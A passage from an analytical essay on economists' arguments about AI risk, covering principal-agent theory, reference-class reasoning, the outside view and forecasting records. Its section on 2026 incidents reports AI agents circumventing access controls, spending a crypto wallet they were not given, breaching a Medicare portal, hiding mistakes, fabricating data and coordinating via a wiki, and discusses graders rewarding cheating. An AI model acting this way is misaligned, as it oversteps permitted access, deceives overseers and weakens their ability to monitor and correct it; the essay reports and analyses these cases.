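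### Firms and states as agents

Hanson also argues that people already live with agents far more capable than any individual. He calls large companies, charities and governments "superintelligent" because their members can together do things no single person could, such as design an airliner. Their goals often differ from the public's, but rivals, courts, elections and the press keep them more or less in check. If people can manage that, Hanson sees no special reason to panic about an AI, especially when organisations of this kind will be supplying and watching it.

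The comparison with firms and states is one of the better arguments against the critics, because powerful agents with goals of their own aren't new. But anyone who makes it must also accept the record of firms and states, which is much worse than that of looms and telephones. Governments killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and companies went on selling asbestos and leaded petrol long after they had been warned.

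Organisations also consist of people, who need rest, talk to journalists and sometimes refuse orders. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false, which may have prevented a nuclear war. A government has to persuade or frighten thousands of people into cooperating. A government run mainly by AI agents would need far fewer people, so the human limits that have restrained states would be weaker.

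### What agents did in 2026

Much of this dispute was hypothetical when Hanson and Christiano had it. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) reports that one of Spotify's chief executives said as early as February that the company's best developers no longer wrote code.

Agents have also gone beyond their instructions. By mid-October OpenAI had published reports of 19 incidents, most from May or June, in which its systems took unauthorised actions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). When a government website blocked one agent's request for data, the agent got around the controls and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds. Another came across a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete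 its task. Both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether this was ethical, then went ahead. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) describes the company's first six reports under a new disclosure policy, which also included attempts to conceal mistakes and invent data.

The case that caused the most political trouble was in Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The public learned of it in September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare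 breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that emails and text messages later revealed delays within the Australian government too.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has suggested that the cause is an incentive problem of a kind economists would recognise. During training, an automated grader scores an agent's work, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the grader fails to detect cheating, it rewards it. The shop owner would have the same problem after a year of paying bonuses on unaudited takings. With the hospital data, the grader did not consistently treat the break-in as a problem.

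These incidents count against Hanson's confidence that the makers of AI will watch it closely. In mid-October, OpenAI disclosed four incidents from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September. In another incident, on 6 October, an automated grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. Fortune (2026) reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. The article is about agents that used a German wiki as their own message board, a small example of the coordination that economists say makes agents harder to manage. A campaigner told the magazine that American transparency laws would not have covered such events.

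Yet the incidents also fit Hanson's story in some ways. The harm was limited, embarrassment and angry governments put pressure on OpenAI, and it changed its practices. OpenAI says it now monitors all training and testing and has cut models off from the live internet during both. It has also said that it doesn't believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

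Nobody can work out a rate of misbehaviour from the 19 reports, because they omit runs in which nothing went wrong or nobody noticed a problem. Controlled experiments are better for that purpose. In an early experiment from 2023, Phelps and Ranson gave agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task, and both overrode the aims of the person they were shopping for. GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training, while GPT-3.5 responded more to differences in who knew what. Two models are too few to show whether smarter agents are harder to manage.

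The events of 2026 show that AI agents can act for long periods without supervision, that they sometimes get around controls to finish a task, and that their makers may not find out for months. Andreessen's description of AI as code that people own and control now looks too simple. But in most of the reported incidents, the agents acted more like overzealous employees than conspirators, and people could correct the behaviour once they knew about it. The incidents are therefore good evidence of autonomy and imperfect control, but much weaker evidence that agents will come to outmatch everyone who tries to correct them, which the critics' argument also requires.

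### Why Noah Smith changed his mind

Smith shares most of the economists' instincts and has explained in public why agents changed his assessment. His *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (March 2023) argued that language models had no plausible way to do so, because they ran only when a person typed something and could only talk. They might explain how to make a weapon, but so could a search engine. If a chatbot did turn against people, he expected it to start with smaller mischief, which would put everyone on guard. Readers complained that he was refuting a claim few people made, since those who worried about AI were mostly worried about what would come next.

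Smith was still fairly relaxed about AI in December 2025. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025), he wrote that people can imagine many technologies causing unforeseen catastrophes, including video games so absorbing that nobody has children, and that a species too frightened to invent anything would have remained hunter-gatherers.

Two months later Smith compared living with AI to sleeping beside a tiger. His pet rabbit had accidentally bitten his finger, and he reflected that a tiger would have killed him. People keep pets that are weaker than they are so that they can restrain them, and until now nobody had needed to apply this rule to intelligence. In a follow-up, *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith admitted that he had been gloomy partly because the rabbit was ill. He also said he had been wrong in 2023, because computer code is a language too, and a model that can write it, run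 it and check the result can do much more than talk.

In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, he said he worries most about a person ordering an obedient AI agent to create a deadly virus. He was surprised by how long an agent could work unsupervised while remaining "a dutiful slave", and he compares such a system to a genie, which he considers more dangerous than a god. He worries less, but still worries, about the world's farm machinery being run by software that nobody understands any longer. He still thinks a robot uprising is unlikely any time soon, because AI needs people to do its physical work, and he expects a very advanced AI to see that peaceful coexistence is in its interest.

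Smith's fear shows the difference between two meanings of "acting for itself" that both sides often confuse. An agent may act without supervision, or it may pursue goals that its user doesn't share. Principal–agent theory is about conflicting goals. If a murderer's agent carried out its orders perfectly, there would be no agency rent, and the arrangement would be a success by the theory's standards. Hanson's answer to the critics therefore largely fails to address Smith's main worry, although laws against murder and good defences against disease would still help.

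Smith now puts the risk at about 10 percent, roughly ten times his earlier figure. His estimate is broader than AI catastrophe because it covers the collapse of civilization as well as extinction. When Shapira suggested 5 percent for a collapse with no recovery, Smith said he couldn't give a useful number. The estimate is also shaky because he reached it partly by arguing with several AI models until their estimates rose from 1.5 percent to 10 percent. His reasons are more informative than his number, because people can check whether agents can do such things and whether defences are keeping up.

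Smith also says that misbehaving agents make him less worried. An agent that doesn't always obey is less useful to a murderer, and he likens it to Petrov. More importantly, he thinks people rarely act on a danger until they have seen a small version of it. He says nobody in America watched sales of explosive fertilizer closely until a bomber used some to kill 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. Hanson told AI Impacts much the same in 2019. He expected clear signs of trouble before it was too late, and thought work on AI's dangers should wait for concrete designs. Those designs now exist, so his reason for waiting largely no longer applies.

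## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

Hanson expects people to manage AI agents because firms manage their employees, and Armstrong replies that regents have deposed child kings. They disagree about AI partly because they reason from different past cases. Economists who cite looms and steam engines have also chosen their cases, and that choice largely determines their base rate.

### The reference class problem

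The couple who wanted to add a room to their house found that eight of their neighbours' ten jobs had taken more than six months. Suppose they now learn that their builder has finished 20 such rooms in other towns, and that five took that long. Their job belongs to both classes, so they could estimate the chance of a long job at 80 percent from the neighbours' record or 25 percent from the builder's. They would like to know how long this builder takes in this street, but the builder has never worked there.

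Philosophers call this question the reference class problem. The logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that any single thing has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes. In 1949 Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but he noted that people may have good statistics about two classes and none about the cases that belong to both. This difficulty applies to AI because there is a long record of inventions and a patchy one of species that outlasted their relatives, but no earlier invention was more intelligent than its inventors.

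The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every interpretation of probability has some version of the problem, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, applies his argument to medicine. A doctor may regard a probability as a belief about one patient, but still has to decide which facts, such as the patient's age or family history, should shape that belief. An economist who calls a 1 percent risk from AI a personal estimate also has to decide which facts should shape it.

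The problem does little harm when there are many similar cases. Planners used Flyvbjerg's database of major projects to adjust cost estimates for Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail, according to *The outside view*, a chapter by the behavioural economist Jason Collins. A planner deciding whether to class a tram with railways or with roads would find many cases in either class, and engineers broadly agree on what makes two projects similar.

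### A hundred inventions and a dozen species

In his Astral Codex Ten post on Cowen, Alexander shows how easily people can produce opposite base rates for AI. Someone might say that there have been a hundred major inventions since the start of farming and none killed humanity, so the risk from a new one is about 0 percent. Alexander replies that a sapient species has produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times and the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, so the risk is about 100 percent.

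LessWrong users call this "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's base rate with one from a different set of cases. Alexander repeats their advice that the only way to win is not to play. He meant the dozen species as a debating reply, not his own estimate, but the claim is still worth checking because even a small chance that it is the right comparison would imply a large risk.

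*Homo sapiens* is the only human species left. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. The Denisovans of Asia and *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from the Indonesian island of Flores, are also extinct.

The rest of the claim is much less certain. Researchers have named about twenty species of early humans and their close relatives, many of them from only a few fragments, and they disagree about which descended from which. The direct line from *Australopithecus* to modern people may have had only five or six steps, and some of those may have involved no replacement. Many researchers think that *Australopithecus anamensis* gradually turned into *Australopithecus afarensis*, Lucy's species. If so, the later species was made up of the earlier one's descendants and did not displace it.

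Others lived side by side for a long time. *Homo habilis*, which Alexander lists as giving way to *Homo erectus*, seems to have shared a lake basin in Kenya with it for nearly half a million years. *Paranthropus*, a relative with huge jaws and a small brain, survived alongside early members of the human genus for more than a million years. The last known *Homo erectus* fossils, from Java, are more than 100,000 years old, and modern humans had probably not reached the island by then.

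Modern humans also had children with the people they met. Most people outside Africa get about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals, and some in Papua New Guinea and the Philippines get several percent from Denisovans. Researchers dispute how much competition, climate, disease and interbreeding each contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. Neanderthals had brains as large as modern people's, so it isn't certain that modern humans were more intelligent.

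Twelve extinctions in twelve cases are also weak evidence that more intelligent relatives caused them. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so nearly every species that lived three million years ago would be extinct by now anyway. A fair test would compare species that met a more intelligent relative with similar species that did not, but there are too few fossils for that.

Only part of Alexander's claim holds up. A handful of human populations disappeared within thousands or tens of thousands of years of meeting modern humans, which is far from a dozen exterminations. These cases are still an uncomfortable precedent because they most resemble the catastrophe people fear from AI. But unlike AI developers, those populations did not design their successors and could not test them first.

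### Six candidate classes

People have proposed other classes for AI besides inventions and successor species. The rates in the first two rows of the table come from Laplace's rule, which gives a cautious estimate even when none of the past cases has gone wrong. The rate for successor species comes from applying the same rule to Alexander's twelve cases, taken at face value.

| Class | Similarity to AI | Main difference | Rate of catastrophe |
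|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | People build them to be useful | They had no goals | About 1 percent, from 0 in 100 |
| General-purpose technologies | They spread through the whole economy | They had no goals, and economists chose them for their economic effects | About 4 percent, from 0 in 24 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | A few people could kill a great many | They don't choose their targets | None so far, but too few kinds to give a rate |
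| Successor species | They may have been more intelligent than their predecessors | They evolved, and nobody designed or tested them | 93 percent, from 12 in 12, but most of the cases are doubtful |
| Conquest by better-equipped societies | Small groups took control of large populations | The conquerors were human and relied on local allies | Nobody seems to have counted |
| New organisations, such as firms | They pursue goals and can do more than any individual | They consist of people, who can refuse or leave | No extinctions, but no agreed count of cases |

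The 24 general-purpose technologies come from a well-known list by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. The rate for these technologies is four times the rate for inventions only because the list is shorter. The difference is not evidence that electricity threatened human survival more than the average invention did.

Weapons of mass destruction are a good comparison for Smith's fear of an obedient agent that helps a murderer. But there are only three main kinds, nuclear, chemical and biological, and chemical weapons could hardly kill everyone. That leaves few relevant cases, and their record is still unfinished.

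In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo compares AI with the European conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean. Readers objected that disease, more than technology or strategy, defeated the indigenous Americans. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso.

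That is a reasonable answer, but these three men are famous because they won. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and four survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. Calculating a success rate would require listing the expeditions before looking at how they ended. Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, admits that his cases prove nothing about AI. They do answer anyone who says a small group can never take over a much larger society. They are less useful as evidence of extinction, since Mexico's native population collapsed after the conquest but more than a million people there still speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs.

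In *An Outside View of AI Control*, Hanson (2017) prefers to compare AI with organisations. Humans began in small bands and later had to learn to live with rulers, guilds, churches and government agencies, which often drift until they mainly serve to perpetuate themselves. When organisations or AIs go wrong, he expects the people closest to the failure to suffer most and to look for better means of control. He adds that people a thousand years ago could have done little to prepare for modern government agencies, and that it wasn't too late to work on controlling them once they existed.

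Hanson's comparison depends on leaving out war. He assumes a "mostly-peaceful" future and says that control failures stayed local "in peacetime", but the worst things governments have done to outsiders happened in wars. He also grants that local failures have larger effects than they used to because the world has become more connected. His argument is sensible within his assumptions, but someone who fears a violent takeover won't accept them.

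One could keep adding classes to the table, such as standing armies, which governments have to train not to stage coups. A reference class may also suit one question and not another. Steam and electricity are fairly good guides to how fast businesses will adopt AI, but neither could resist correction, so they are poor guides to whether an AI agent would.

This may be why Narayanan and Kapoor, who use past technologies to predict the speed of change, reject them as a basis for estimating the probability of extinction. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* lists three reference classes that forecasters have tried: animal extinctions, past transformations such as the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. They think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They are right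 that the resemblance is weak, but their objection also rules out using a history of safe inventions to show that the probability is very low.

### Mixing two classes

A natural response is to use more than one class. Suppose someone gives inventions a weight of 90 percent and successor species a weight of 10 percent, and accepts the rates in the table. Then

risk = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 93% = 10.2%.

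More than nine tenths of that total comes from the class with the small weight. Other weights give very different answers.

| Weight on successor species | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 5 percent | 5.6 percent |
| 10 percent | 10.2 percent |
| 30 percent | 28.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 47 percent |

A sceptic who spent years collecting data on inventions, and cut their rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, would lower the risk in the fourth row only from 10.2 to 9.4 percent. Cutting the weight on successor species from 10 percent to 1 percent would lower it from 10.2 to 1.9 percent without any new data. With Alexander's original figures of 0 and 100 percent, the risk equals the weight, so someone who used them to reach a 10 percent risk would have assumed that number when choosing the weight, not learned it from the historical record.

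The estimate also depends on the rate for successor species, which the fossil evidence gives good reason to doubt. Replacing 93 percent with 50 percent in the original mixture gives a risk of 5.9 percent. This correction is useful, but it doesn't explain the choice of weight.

Counting past cases cannot determine the weight, because AI can belong to both groups. It is already an invention, and it may also come to resemble a more intelligent species. A person who chooses a weight of 10 percent is judging how far the things that made inventions safe, or successor species dangerous, will apply to AI. That judgement must be justified by considering such things as whether AI systems pursue goals, copy themselves, or need anything that people also need.

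Technical experts have no special authority on some parts of this question. Fisher and Severini argue that prominent disputes about AI's future are better understood as disagreements about the history of technological change than about the machines. They were studying whether AI will transform society, not whether it will do harm, but deciding how much weight to give past cases involves a similar judgement about history. Temperament may also play a part. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and explained his own concern by saying he was "mildly depressed".

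### The dispute over the outside view

Hanson has defended the outside view for more than twenty years, mainly by arguing that people forecast badly when they use the inside view. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 message to a mailing list for futurists, he asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture the process that will produce an invention instead of checking how long similar inventions took. He wrote in the same discussion that the inside view "is so often bad" that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, though he did not claim that a crude outside view is accurate. He compared it to simple linear models, which often predict better than experts do, although the world is not linear. He also warned that forecasters who leave out cases because they know which way those cases would push the result may bias it.

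He later suggested that people like the inside view because it lets them show off what they know, so they find reasons why the present case is exceptional, as investors did during the dot-com boom. This is a good reason to be cautious about any detailed story, whether it ends in catastrophe or with markets and courts keeping AI safe.

Yudkowsky (2010) replied by asking what the experiments had tested. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes one in which people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week early, while people who were simply asked for a date expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished three days early on average. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had usually finished one day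 before, so they would have predicted more accurately by relying on that answer alone.

Yudkowsky accepts predicting from past cases for student essays, because one essay is much like another. He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after drawing many similar ones. His test is whether the new case is about as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. An AI more capable than people fails that test when compared with past inventions, and also when compared with farming, industry or extinct species.

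Three writers have compared AI with three different classes of past cases. A LessWrong writer called taw put the belief in superhuman AI in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson put AI in a class with farming and industry, and expected economic growth to speed up enormously. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, it would be the origin of life and the origin of human design, both of which made extrapolation from the past look foolish. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that AI belonged to their class. So the classes can't settle the dispute beforehand, and all three predictions may be wrong.

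Yudkowsky also complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to end a discussion, by implying that anyone who argues further is only making excuses. Hanson replied in the comments that this was unfair. He said he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had, and objected that they relied on abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" whose value nobody had established. He regards the outside and inside views as two ends of a scale, with reasoning from familiar surface features at the outside end and longer chains of inference at the inside end. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to stop the conversation, but maintained that the post he was criticising had done so.

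In a more revealing exchange in the same comments, Hanson thought the obvious reference class for contact with aliens was past contact between human societies, which suggests danger. Yudkowsky asked why we shouldn't instead expect very peaceful aliens, since such contacts have become more peaceful as technology advanced. He pointed out that Hanson reasons much like this about AIs when he expects them to trade with people. Hanson may have good reasons for treating aliens and AIs differently, but they would have to be about aliens and AIs themselves, not about how often something has happened in the past.

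Yudkowsky's alternative is to reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions will be vague. The best case for this is an imaginary dialogue in his earlier post *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). Plato argues that souls survive death because life must follow death as waking follows sleep. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and does not relight. Two people who each find their own comparison obvious have nothing further to discuss, but if they argue about what happens inside a living body, they can eventually look for evidence.

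Yudkowsky gives the last word to Plato, who says that two people who reason about causes may only be agreeing on a mistake, and that either of their rough comparisons might have been more reliable. This objection is serious because a causal theory of superhuman AI has no record of success either. Yudkowsky is right that the experiments on shoppers and students don't show that a history of looms can predict what AI will do. But they do show that confident people often miss things, and he could have missed something in his own theory too.

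Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress, proposed giving up the term "outside view" altogether. He had once warmly recommended the outside view, but changed his mind after noticing how many different things people did in its name. *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists several, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive appears on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class.

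Kokotajlo worries that people trust the other methods because reference classes have a good reputation, which those methods haven't earned. Someone who says that extinction is unlikely "on the outside view" may have counted hundreds of cases or may just find the idea weird, and Kokotajlo wants people to say which. He also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which has fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, Flyvbjerg's 243 dams are a reference class, while Kokotajlo's own three conquerors and Alexander's dozen species are analogies.

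A reviewer of the post objected that people also misuse words like "truth", and that misuse is no reason to abandon a useful idea. The reviewer thought it would be enough to ask people what they meant. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger advice. Another reader still used the terms to draw a broad contrast between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms, without assuming that either was better. The milder advice seems sufficient, since the harm comes from not saying which cases one has counted, and people can fail to say this even if they avoid the term.

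### Can a rule choose the class?

People might still avoid reference class tennis if they could agree on a rule for choosing the class. One proposal is to fix the class before looking at its rate, as medical researchers register a trial before they know the result. This would stop people from searching for a class that supports what they already believe. But it would be hard to do honestly now, because everyone in the debate knows roughly what each class implies.

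Choosing the reference class in advance also doesn't guarantee that it is relevant. Someone who decided in 1944 to judge the atomic bomb by the record of earlier explosives would have chosen impartially and still made Admiral Leahy's mistake. Only someone who knew how the bomb worked could have corrected that mistake.

Following Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class leaves few cases, because recent AI is almost the only invention that chooses its own actions. A sceptic might therefore count AI models themselves, since companies have released hundreds and none has caused a catastrophe. This record is good evidence about systems of similar ability. But developers keep making models more capable, which is what worries people most, and the record is much weaker evidence about systems that could outmatch the people overseeing them.

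A better rule is to prefer features that cause the outcome. An insurer estimating how long a man will live asks whether he smokes, because smoking shortens lives. Insurers can find such features without a theory, because they have millions of records and can test which facts predict early death. No invention on the list has caused extinction, so nobody can learn from the data which features make an invention more likely to cause it.

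Forecasters therefore have to identify the causes by argument. Inventions may have been safe because they had no goals, because their failures stayed local, or because people could switch them off. Neanderthals may have disappeared because they needed the same food and land as modern humans. If so, the comparison is worrying only if AI systems come to seek things people need, such as land or electricity. A forecaster who chooses a reference class on this basis is already relying on an inside view, a judgment about how AI itself will behave.

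Averaging over all the classes only hides this step, because the average depends on how finely someone divides the list, as it did with the possible intentions of Alexander's aliens. Equal weights on inventions and successor species give a risk of 47 percent. If a sceptic divides inventions into machines, medicines and means of communication, each with a rate of 1 percent, the average of the four classes is 24 percent.

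A range may be more honest than a single probability. Andrew Lohn (2026), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, imagines someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six, and only seeing another side would narrow that range. He recommends that policymakers use tools for handling uncertainty that don't require a single probability. In the mixture, weights between 1 and 30 percent give risks from about 2 to 29 percent. Policymakers don't need a more exact figure to justify a precaution that is worth taking at 2 percent.

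The outside view is still useful when the choice of reference class is disputed. *The Outside View isn't magic* describes its main role as exposing an incomplete model or a human bias. For example, the record of past inventions refutes a causal story which implies that one in five major inventions should have ended the world. The record provides little evidence about a story that applies only to machines that pursue goals, so whoever proposes that story has to defend it in other ways.

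The usual way to combine the two views is Bayes' rule, which *Outside View as the Main Debiasing Technique* also recommends. One can treat the 10 percent weight as the probability that AI will behave like a successor species rather than an ordinary invention. Evidence four times as likely if AI behaves like a successor species as if it behaves like an ordinary invention would raise the weight to about 31 percent and the risk to about 29 percent. Evidence favoring the ordinary invention by the same ratio would lower the weight to under 3 percent and the risk to about 3.5 percent. Such evidence could come from experiments on whether more capable agents accept correction when they have a chance to avoid it.

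## Whose predictions about AI have been right so far?

Nobody can yet judge a forecast of extinction by 2100, but the target dates of many forecasts about AI's abilities have already passed. Some of these forecasts came from economists who relied on base rates, and others came from people who fear a catastrophe.

### Caplan's midterm

ChatGPT got a D on Bryan Caplan's autumn 2022 labour economics midterm. Afterwards, Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He doubted that AI was an exception, though he allowed that it could be, and said the excitement looked more like mass hysteria than a sensible reaction. He did not list the technologies behind his figure, which was probably an impression rather than a count.

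Matthew Barnett, who studied trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI, bet Caplan $500 that he was wrong. By 30 January 2029 Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. Caplan grades the answers as if a student had written them, and Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five. If Barnett thinks the grading is unfair, he can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, another economist at George Mason.

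GPT-4 came out within three months, and Caplan graded its answers to the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, when 60 was enough for an A and only three students had done better. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan says he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an AI had an even chance of an A on each exam, independently of the others, Caplan would win his bet with Barnett about 89 percent of the time. After grading GPT-4 on this one exam, he put his chance of winning at 10 to 15 percent.

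Caplan first thought that GPT-4 had learned from his blog post about the exam, though friends assured him that it had no new training data. To check, he gave it the midterm for a new course. It scored 74 out of 90, the top score, and he called it "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). Barnett graded the first exam himself in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and also gave it an A, but he was not yet sure that the AI could win the bet.

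Caplan admitted that "base rates have clearly failed me" but did not concede the bet, partly because he might still win by luck and partly because inflation was reducing the amount he would owe. He doesn't seem to have conceded since, and the terms give him until 2029.

One surprise doesn't refute the 95 percent figure, since AI may belong to the other 5 percent. But a rule like this can never identify the exceptions, which is also the weakness of Alexander's rock. As one of Caplan's readers pointed out, someone who always bets against new technologies will be right at least 95 percent of the time and will miss every one that changes the world. Another reader doubted, fairly, that exam marks are much evidence of usefulness at work. Caplan changed his mind about what AI can do, but much less about its effect on the world, and he has since bet Karnofsky that AI will take decades to transform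 the economy.

### Hanson's century

Robin Hanson told AI Impacts in September 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. He had earlier worked out a similar figure from AI researchers' own estimates of how far their fields had come. For example, if researchers say their field has covered 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, it needs another 180 years at the same pace.

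Hanson also compared the boom of the time with those of the 1960s and 1990s, when demonstrations of new abilities had made people excited about AI. He thought AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, was impressive but no more exceptional than the best results of earlier booms. He did not expect a sudden leap either. But he granted that if AI were equally likely to arrive in any year, even an average wait of two centuries would mean a half-percent chance next year, which would be high enough to act on.

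Seven years later, Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, pointed to a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 98 percent correctly, at an average cost of under $3 each. In September 2026 OpenAI also published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

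Hanson's estimate has not strictly failed, because he meant AI that can do nearly everything people do, and the systems of 2026 can't do most physical work. But if reaching that point took at least a century of steady progress, the years since 2019 would have covered no more than 7 percent of the distance. That is hard to believe given how much more AI can do now than in 2019.

He had taken the outside view before and reached a different answer, because he used a different history. In 2000 his study of long-run economic growth suggested that computers able to replace most human labour might arrive within a century. In 2019 he looked at seventy years of computer science and concluded that such computers were probably further off than that.

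### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, ran a much larger test with 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events up to about two years ahead, and the others were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The participants estimated the chance of various disasters, tried to persuade one another, and could earn money for doing so.

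The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. For extinction from any cause, the figures in the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* were 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Hardly any of the participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. The participants who worried most about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated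 how worried everyone else was.

The experts were not a fair sample of their fields. About 42 percent had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people already worried about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The medians can also depend on how the question was worded. In a separate survey, the public's estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when people answered in odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and were probably less affected, but nobody knows by how much.

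By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, so the institute could check who had been right. Four of those 38 were about AI's test results. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
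| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

Superforecasters and experts both expected too little of AI, and superforecasters expected less. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups expected too much of green technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost far more than either group expected. Caplan's rule that new technologies underdeliver would have helped their forecasts on those questions but hurt their forecasts on AI.

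Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur. Still, extending a trend is also a kind of outside view, and it did better than most people's judgement.

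The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought extinction was. People who were right about mathematics tests or carbon capture were no more likely to be optimists about AI than pessimists.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and more time. It chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background papers, talked by video and learned to summarise each other's arguments well.

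The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent during the project. The worried participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. "Existential catastrophe" includes the collapse of civilization as well as extinction. Many participants said that the project's arguments had not caused these small changes.

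The two sides mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming but disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically important kinds of mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

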